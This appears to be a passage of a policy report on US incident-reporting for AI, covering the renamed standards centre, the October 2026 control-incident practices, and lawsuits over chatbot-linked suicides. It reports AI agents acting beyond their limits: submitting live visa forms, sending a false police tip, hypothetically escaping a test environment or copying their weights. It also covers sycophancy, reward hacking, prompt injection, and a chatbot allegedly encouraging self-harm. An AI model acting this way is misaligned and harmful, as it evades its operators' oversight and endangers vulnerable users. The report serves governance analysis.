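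Some evidence from before the announcement supports Carson. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published five days earlier, reported that the planned name still included "safety" and that an early draft of the press release left the centre with largely the same responsibilities. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Lutnick had said on 27 May that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", though he added that the government would not regulate AI.

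Carson was mostly right about the testing. The centre had published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025 and continued that work under the new name, and its partnerships with developers survived. Carvao's account better describes the centre's purpose. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had said it was concerned with reducing the risks of AI models and with watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. By March 2026, the first focus area on NIST's list was getting more Americans to use AI.

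Carvao overstated how much public accountability there was to lose, since the centre had never had powers over companies or a known system for collecting incidents. The centre had also set bias aside before Lutnick took office, though his list made it harder for a later director to bring the subject back.

### The second renaming

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to change older documents, so a search for official material on AI incidents now needs both the old and new terms.

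Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) and said the technology was "not artificial" but "very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A simple hiring tool can therefore count as super intelligence, although many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

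The order does not mention the centre, and there seems to be no separate public announcement of its new name. NIST updated its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. Executive Gov reported that by October the centre was using the new name on advice it wrote with the NSA and CISA about incidents in AI training and testing.

The centre kept its remit when its name changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word. The only changes are that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces his references to the Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organisations. The centre's work has continued in the same direction, and on 24 November it published a draft on measuring "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do. It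 invited comments until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

The order may matter more if Congress changes the legal definition of AI. Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a federal definition of SI and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a commentary by lawyers published on Mondaq, expects mainly administrative effects for now, but notes that agencies use the existing definition in contracts, grants and reporting obligations. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable systems, reporting duties that depend on the definition could stop covering simpler tools, including many used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

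## Which incidents does the US centre ask developers to report?

Since Howard Lutnick rewrote its remit in June 2025, the US centre appears to have publicly asked developers for only one kind of incident report. In October 2026 it joined two security agencies in asking companies that train and test AI agents to report when an agent oversteps its operator's limits without being told to. Reporting is voluntary, and the request does not cover people who misuse a model, chatbots that give users dangerous advice, or hiring tools that discriminate. NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been considering guidance on some of these harms since May 2026, but as of November it had not committed to issuing any.

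### The Action Plan's task

The October request grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for planning to limit the damage to "critical services or infrastructure" if AI systems fail. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes in full the passage that gave NIST the lead. NIST and the centre were to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams would have standards, procedures and equipment suited to AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", portable gear that a team can take to the scene.

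This was a request for better incident response, which need not involve telling the government anything. In slides for NIST in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished incident response from incident reporting. It described response as containing an incident and recovering from it, which is done by a company's own staff and the affected parties. Reporting is formally notifying a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred.

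NIST also had a cybersecurity guide to build on, SP 800-61, which dates back to 2004. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) revised it as *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* three months before the Action Plan came out. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) explained that the guide serves every organisation's incident response team and covers cybersecurity incidents. A hacked AI system fits easily into such a guide, but a system that hurts someone without having been attacked does not.

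In 2025 the centre held three workshops and reviewed research on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. In its March 2026 report, it noted repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring methods, including how to monitor incidents (NIST, 2026).

### Two categories in May 2026

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. M S Raunak of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Peter Cihon of the centre opened it by proposing to divide AI incidents into two categories.

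The first category, "AI under attack", covers events in which someone compromises an AI system. Its working definition of an incident, taken from a playbook by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, is anything that without lawful authority actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of connected systems and data. The examples include stealing a model, corrupting its training data, and prompt injection (planting hostile instructions, as in agent hijacking).

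The second category, "AI-induced incidents", covers harm that an AI system causes through its development, use or malfunction, which is very close to the ordinary meaning of an AI incident. Unlike the first category, it requires the harm to have already happened. Under this wording, a malfunction that nearly hurts someone does not count, although an attack that is about to succeed counts as a cybersecurity incident.

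Raunak and Cihon split the second category into misuse and malfunction. Their examples of misuse were a criminal getting a model's help to build a biological weapon, a state running hacking operations through many accounts, and someone training an uncensored copy of a model from its outputs. They gave four kinds of malfunction:

- hallucinations;
- reward hacking and specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a task by a route its designers did not intend;
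- "Sycophancy, encouraging user delusions or self-harm";
- operational failures where the stakes are high, as in critical infrastructure.

The third item shows that staff still treated harm to an ordinary chatbot user as an incident, despite the security remit. Eleven months after Lutnick set the centre's tasks without mentioning chatbots, one of its officials presented such harm as something responders might need to handle. The examples did not include discrimination.

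However, Raunak and Cihon wrote that harms across the whole category "may be scoped, e.g., to national security and public safety", which left open whether other harms would count. Their plan for future work also left this open. NIST and the centre meant to start with two projects, one on attacks and one on misuse and malfunction. The second would focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". Taken literally, "particularly" gives those harms priority without excluding others.

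Whether this limit excludes chatbot harms depends on the meaning of "public safety", which the two officials did not define. The term could cover any danger to members of the public, whether a chatbot encourages one teenager to self-harm or has a fault that endangers thousands of users. Sycophancy would then belong in the guidance. Officials could also read "public safety" alongside "national security" and restrict it to events that threaten many people at once, such as the failure of a power grid. Neither reading would easily cover a biased hiring tool or a false legal answer, because these usually damage someone's income, rights or court case.

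Other speakers took a broader view. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that backs technology for US intelligence agencies, included discrimination in a list of unintentional AI failures that it had drawn up in 2021. The keynote speaker, Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, inequality and false information among the risks in his slides, which NIST has posted. Workshop participants were therefore shown these harms, even though NIST's own examples left some of them out.

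NIST's invitation was aimed more at security and industry. It listed AI developers, service providers, incident responders, critical infrastructure partners, academics, cybersecurity professionals and government stakeholders. It did not mention consumer or civil rights organisations, although some civil society groups attended. However, NIST gave misuse and malfunction a session and two breakout groups, the same as attacks on AI.

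Sean McGregor, executive director of the AI Incident Database, suggested a different division into accidents, security incidents and misuse. He argued that misuse becomes a security matter when a model has guardrails, so it is a security incident if a company's hosted model answers a request it is not supposed to answer.

McGregor's approach would bring much misuse within a security remit without changing the remit. What counts would depend on each company's rules, so a model explaining how to make a bomb would be a security incident only if its company had forbidden it to do so. The approach would not bring in accidents. For example, a person who confides in a chatbot and receives harmful encouragement may never have made a forbidden request.

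### The October practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The centre worked on them with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They cover a much narrower subject than either category from May.

The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", where "SI" is the administration's new name for AI. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight, but they can be implicit.

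"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed the action. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in an email, the National Law Review explains, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. An incident caused primarily by prompt injection is therefore not a control incident. The agencies apply the same reasoning to a model that someone deliberately built with a backdoor. The definition is meant to cover cases in which the agent itself departed from its task.

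The agencies distinguished a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network without instruction. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything. The agencies' examples include operating physical equipment without authority, contacting outsiders, making unauthorised payments and exploiting a weakness that a person left open by mistake.

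Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. Some control incidents therefore cause no harm and are not AI incidents in the usual sense.

The agencies also defined a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For instance, an agent might find a password that would let it out of its test environment, but engineers stop the test before it uses the password. Hoefer thinks near-misses are valuable because a collection of them can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. For agents, covering near-misses corrects the weakness in the May definition, which required harm to have occurred.

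The centre's earlier draft guidance, from July 2024, covered only the deliberate use of models to cause harm, and it left developers to collect the information. The October practices exclude actions that an attacker directs, and they ask developers to send information to the government. On this one subject, the centre asks developers for more under its security remit than it did as a safety institute.

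#### Who should report

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA particularly had in mind unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies added that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

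A company that runs a public chatbot does not closely match this audience, because its product is already on the market with its normal safeguards on and most conversations with it are not long, unsupervised tasks. But the same company may well be in the audience for its other work, since several of the largest chatbot developers also train and test agents. The centre could ask it to report an agent that sends an unauthorised email during a test without asking it to report what its chatbot told a suicidal user.

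The stated audience also leaves out organisations harmed by someone else's agents. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, raised this in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar, December). He wrote that four developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that about half had reached an outside party. None of the victims he listed was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap he describes follows from the stated audience.

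He advises victims to treat such an event as an intrusion and report it to CISA, law enforcement and others. This could split the evidence, with the developer's account going to the centre and the NSA and the victim's going to CISA. The developer can see what the agent said and which commands it issued, but often only the victim can see what those commands did. CISA helped write the practices, so the agencies are well placed to compare the two accounts if they choose to.

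#### What to report, and to whom

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. The first is to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. The second is to meet existing legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with the centre and the NSA. The third is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

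The agencies want the voluntary reports to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why it took them, rather than only list the systems it compromised. An ordinary breach report might establish which files an intruder copied, but it would seldom explain why an agent on a routine test went looking for them. The centre would need that explanation to test other models for the same fault.

Hoefer notes that a useful report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. At the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum warned NIST against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Forum has an interest in this because it represents companies that would have to report, but developers will probably volunteer less information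 if they fear that doing so will create a legal duty.

Developers still face some pressure to comply with the request. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, although the agencies said they were not giving legal guidance. If courts or insurers adopt that benchmark, a company that ignored the request might have to explain why.

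### The White House's separate demand

A week before the agencies published their practices, the White House made a broader demand through its new Super Intelligence Force, which said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The group described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

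The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website during testing. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. UA.News noted that the report of the demand did not specify how officials would check compliance or what penalties companies might face. Without checks or penalties, this duty may differ little in practice from a voluntary request.

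A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, the defence department's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. On 3 November, Hoefer still described the process as an assignment, and he gave no definition, deadline or recipient for the reports.

The Force's interests are broader than those of the three agencies. Hoefer writes that it is looking at incidents involving advanced models in general, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This includes attacks outside the definition of a control incident. The Force's examples and its appeal to national security suggest that it did not mean to include cases such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, although the phrase "incidents involving their models" literally covers them. Michael's process will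 have to settle whether they count.

His design will also affect how much the centre learns. If developers report to the defence department, the centre may depend on that department to pass on their reports. The executive order of June 2026 put other agencies in charge of classified cyber testing, so this would be the second time in a few months that information relevant to the centre's work went first to another part of government.

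A duty to report incidents immediately can help only once a company knows that something has happened. In July, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but an immediate-reporting rule would have shortened it only by days, because Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time.

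### What NIST plans next

In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the May workshop, setting out plans to adapt SP 800-61, its cybersecurity guide, to AI. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

This commitment is weaker than the one in May, when Raunak and Cihon listed misuse and malfunction as one of the first two projects NIST and the centre planned. The order of events may partly explain the change, since the October practices had by then dealt with some malfunctions by agents. NIST also plans a separate set of voluntary principles for highly capable agents that act outside their intended task during training and evaluation. That description matches the October practices so closely that it may refer to them.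 If so, agents now have their own guidance, and Part B would mainly cover the remaining harms.

The workshop gave NIST a good reason to write it. As MeriTalk notes, keeping attackers out of an AI system does not stop it from hurting people with wrong answers or unintended actions, so Part A would not help with a chatbot that nobody had hacked. Neither MeriTalk nor ExecutiveGov mentions chatbots or discrimination in its account of the report, so it is unclear whether the May item on sycophancy is still part of the plan.

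Part B would not necessarily create a reporting channel either. SP 800-61 is a guide to handling incidents, and an addition to it might cover how to investigate a malfunction but not how to report it to the centre. NIST's separate plan to examine AI-specific needs for reporting and information-sharing is more relevant to reporting. ExecutiveGov reports that this work could lead to changes in SP 800-150, a guide to sharing information on cyber threats.

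Workshop participants wanted reports to use common formats and consistent terms, so that people could compare incidents. They also wanted contracts that require suppliers to notify customers of an incident and preserve the evidence. A business that uses an AI product often lacks the technical records needed to explain a failure, because the model's developer or a cloud company holds them.

They also identified a conflict between keeping records of prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The conflict would probably be greatest for chatbot harms. The main evidence that a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm is the conversation, which may contain details of the person's health and family that they never expected an official to read.

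NIST set no deadlines for this work. It plans to form a community of people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere to discuss incident management in general. A second group, Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium, will bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Its members had already commented on the October practices.

### Six incidents compared

The table applies the practices, the plans and the Force's demand to six incidents. All are hypothetical except the third, which resembles the visa case. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. "Part A" and "Part B" refer to the additions to SP 800-61 that NIST is considering.

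| Incident | October practices | Planned NIST guidance | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals a model's weights | No request to report to the centre; existing legal duties to CISA may apply | Part A would probably cover it | Covered as a breach |
| A prompt injection makes an AI assistant leak private files | No request to report to the centre; existing legal duties to CISA may apply | Part A would probably cover it | Probably covered |
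| An agent under test files real government forms | Voluntary report to the centre and the NSA | Separate principles for agents | Covered |
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | No request | Part B might cover it, depending on the meaning of "public safety" | Unclear |
| A hiring tool marks down women | No request | Not covered if NIST keeps the limit suggested in May | Probably not covered |
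| A chatbot gives a false legal answer | No request | Part B might cover it, but only without that limit | Probably not covered |

Whether the centre would want a developer to report stolen model weights depends on who took them. Theft by a human hacker is a cybersecurity incident. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without being instructed to, that would be a control incident, and the centre would want the developer to report it.

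Prompt injection can make incidents hard to classify. Two agents might leak the same files, one because an attacker told it to and the other on its own initiative. Only the second leak is a control incident, but the developer may not know which kind occurred until it searches the agent's records for hidden instructions. A cautious company could wait for the result before reporting anything. The centre would benefit more if companies reported early and corrected the classification later.

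The visa case fits the October definition well. Anthropic had given its model a practice copy of a government form to complete. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. Nobody had hacked the model or directed it to the live site, and Hoefer concludes that the episode looks a lot like a control incident. A report limited to compromised systems might have left it out, since the State Department said no systems were compromised. But Anthropic disclosed the episode before the agencies published their practices, so the disclosure is not evidence that the practices lead to reports.

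The self-harm case is not a control incident under the October definition, though it is harder to classify than the table suggests. Someone could argue that it is one because the chatbot broke its developer's policy against encouraging self-harm without being instructed to. But the definition concerns limits that set the scope of an agent's task or preserve human oversight. A chatbot that gives a terrible answer is still holding a conversation, as its operator deployed it to do, even though it is doing so badly. The stated audience also supports excluding this case.

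The hiring tool and the false legal answer are both malfunctions in the ordinary sense, and NIST has definitions broad enough to include them. Its 2024 profile for generative AI listed violations of rights among the harms an incident can cause. Hallucinations were also on the May list, so the false legal answer is slightly more likely to qualify than the hiring tool. But the suggested limit to national security and public safety would exclude both.

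NIST has a practical reason to limit reports, because chatbots make false statements constantly and no agency could read a report on each one. At the workshop, McGregor warned about misuse that "we are approaching an infinity", apparently meaning the number of cases. But NIST could limit reports by severity instead of by subject, for example by asking for them when a malfunction contributes to a death or serious injury, or affects more than a certain number of people. A suicide linked to a chatbot would then qualify, as would a hiring tool that had rejected thousands of women, but most wrong answers to legal questions would not.

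## Who is told when a chatbot harms a user?

Neither the UK institute nor the US centre asks companies to report cases where a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, and no other public body in either country seems to receive such reports promptly. State attorneys general, regulators and courts act on chatbot harms, but they usually learn of them from bereaved families, complaints or the companies' own publications. The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager, is one of the best-documented examples.

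### The Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents later found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his devices. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They also allege that ChatGPT's replies validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him practical information and urged him to hide the signs from his family.

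The parents say OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 messages in their son's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. By their account, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. They also say that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, but that the last photograph he sent, hours before he died, received a self-harm score of 0%. They allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or passed them to a human reviewer, and did neither.

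These are allegations about automated scores. In their account of the monitoring, the parents do not identify any employee who saw the scores. Even if every figure is right, OpenAI may have "known" about Adam only in the sense that its computers held the data. Any law requiring companies to report incidents they know about would have to specify whether that counts as knowing.

There is better evidence that OpenAI knew of a general weakness. On the day the parents sued, it published a post admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI wrote that the model might point a user to a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that broke its own rules many messages later. It said it had learned this "over time", but not when. The parents also cite OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They say it scored 100% on a self-harm measure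 when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% in longer conversations. A regulator could have used this information without reading anyone's private messages, because the weakness affected long conversations in general.

The court appears to have been the first public body to receive this account of ChatGPT's role, 137 days after the death. Police or a medical examiner normally look into a teenager's sudden death, but their findings don't have to mention a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes another lawsuit, in which the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from seizure medication. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the complaint, so a search of official death records for AI incidents would probably miss her death.

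### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the Raines' claims in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

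The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, blamed OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. The family's argument would make the case a malfunction, while OpenAI's would make it misuse, though an unusual kind because the accused user was also the person who died.

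In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The proceeding was then still far from a finding on whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

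The families' lawsuits also face several unsettled legal questions, described in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Product liability law covers products but not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. AI companies may also invoke the constitutional protection of speech, or Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what others post. If these defences succeed early, the cases could end before the families obtain much of OpenAI's internal evidence, and the public would lose one of its few ways of learning what the company knew.

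Newer lawsuits also raise the question of whether OpenAI should have warned someone. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They say a police investigation named prolonged AI-generated philosophical discussion as a contributing factor. If so, the police had linked a chatbot to the death, but the case reached a California court only because the family sued, almost six months later.

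In a separate group of cases about a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued in November 2026 that courts should not hold it to the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats of violence (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A court could impose a duty to warn without requiring any incident reporting. A warning to a parent or the police might save the person in danger, but a regulator would not learn from it that the same product was failing other users.

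### How a chatbot learns to flatter

The Raines partly blame GPT-4o's sycophancy, which Raunak and Cihon listed as a malfunction at NIST's workshop in May 2026. After OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it explained how sycophancy can arise. That update came out two weeks after Adam died, so it can't have affected him. The Raines' complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was apologising for that update, so the admission is weak evidence about the version Adam used. However, OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

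OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training method. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, so changing the weights can change which answer scores highest.

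In a hypothetical example, an angry user asks a chatbot whether to quit a job on the spot. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 3 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If quality carries 90% of the weight and approval 10%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.5 to 4.5. If the two carry equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.5 to 5.5, even if nobody intended to make the chatbot flattering.

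OpenAI's update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger mental health.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. The company had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured success partly by user approval, which had helped cause the fault. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

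OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) recounts that users had complained publicly about the model's tone.

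No government could have found and fixed the fault that quickly. But OpenAI's account does not mention notifying one, and officials seem to have relied on its blog posts like everyone else. OpenAI did not report that the update had hurt anyone, so on its evidence this was a near-miss. A company could easily report such an event, because it had a known date, a suspected cause and a fix. The earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in the consumer app until February 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

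### How many users might be at risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of serious distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, using a total of about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
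|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together because one person may show several signs. They also don't show what caused the signs. Many people who are already suicidal will talk to a chatbot that has hundreds of millions of users, and some may get good advice from it.

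Rare conditions are hard to count even with a good detector. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Its own staff chose the definitions, and outsiders can't check the figures without access to the conversations.

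Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Under any reporting system, a company and a regulator could therefore read the same conversation and disagree about whether the chatbot had failed.

OpenAI estimated that its latest changes had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish how many remained, which is the most useful number for incident collection. Its newer model gave acceptable answers in 91% of a set of test conversations. The 9% failure rate cannot be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose those tests for their difficulty and said the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The public therefore has an estimate of how many people are in danger, but not of how many are in danger, or in greater danger, because of ChatGPT.

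### Who finds out in the United States?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the broadest federal request for information. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers and how they monitored it after release. The FTC used its power to gather information for studies, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

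Such an order can produce a lot of information about past incidents, but it does not require companies to keep reporting new ones. It usually leads to a study, which can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Members of the public can also complain to the FTC about a chatbot, though most would first have to learn that a consumer agency takes such complaints.

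State attorneys general have been more confrontational. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include chatbots that assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states also argue that sycophancy and imitation of human emotion helped OpenAI make users dependent.

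These cases show that public bodies see chatbot harm as part of their job, but lawsuits are a slow way for them to learn about it. The states sued more than a year after Adam Raine's parents did, and relied partly on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions. An attorney general can use a lawsuit to obtain internal records, but must already know enough to file one.

Private lawsuits have the same weakness, because families must find the conversations, connect them with the harm and hire lawyers. A user who recovers, lives alone or deletes the chats may never appear in any record. Four more individuals or families sued OpenAI on the same day as the eight states, and the organisation behind their cases expects those cases to join the proceeding that includes the Raines' lawsuit.

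California has come closest to regular reporting. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including by referring users to crisis services. From 1 July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must describe their procedures and give the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, without identifying users.

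This figure will measure how often a safeguard operated, not how often it failed. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. Depending on how the company counted, his conversations could have added 100 referrals to an annual report without any indication that he had died. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the chatbot had become better at spotting them, or that more people were using it. SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them, so individual failures would still become known mainly through the courts.

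### Who finds out in the United Kingdom?

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The act mainly covers search engines and services where users share material with each other. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web can fall outside both groups. In February 2026 the government announced it would close this gap by applying the act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

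Those preventive duties require companies to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce it and give users a way to complain to them. Ofcom can demand information, fine companies that break the rules and require some of the largest services to publish regular transparency reports. It uses complaints from the public to spot wider problems, but does not resolve individual cases. None of this requires a company to tell Ofcom promptly when its chatbot has encouraged a user to self-harm.

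Extending the illegal content duties may not cover all such encouragement either. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales only if the encouragement is intended. When an automated tool produces the material, the intent that matters under the act is that of whoever controls the tool. A company whose chatbot agrees with a suicidal user because of a training fault did not intend that result, so the chatbot's replies could be dangerous without being illegal.

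Coroners in England and Wales investigate individual deaths, including suicides. They can hear evidence from families and the police, which may include the dead person's conversations with a chatbot. A coroner who thinks other people could die in the same way must send a report to someone who could prevent it, such as a company, ministry or regulator. The recipient has 56 days to reply, and the reports are normally public. Such a report could give Ofcom or the technology ministry the kind of account that the UK institute does not collect.

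The coroner would still have to learn about the chatbot. When a child dies, Ofcom can use the Online Safety Act to obtain information from an online service for the coroner, but this power is of little help if the chatbot falls outside the act. Coroners also investigate only deaths, so there would be no inquest if a teenager survived after following a chatbot's advice, even though that teenager would be a valuable source of evidence about the fault.

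The table summarises the information about harm to chatbot users that each recipient can expect to receive. It excludes what companies may say in private.

| Recipient | Prompt reports from companies | Periodic statistics | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | No request | None | Tests of models |
| FTC | No general duty | None; one set of orders to seven companies | Complaints and investigations |
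| State attorneys general | No general duty | None | Complaints, whistleblowers and published admissions |
| US courts | None | None | Lawsuits, usually long after the harm |
| California's Office of Suicide Prevention | None | Crisis referrals, yearly from July 2027 | Descriptions of companies' procedures |
| UK institute | No known request | None | Research on emotional reliance and other social effects |
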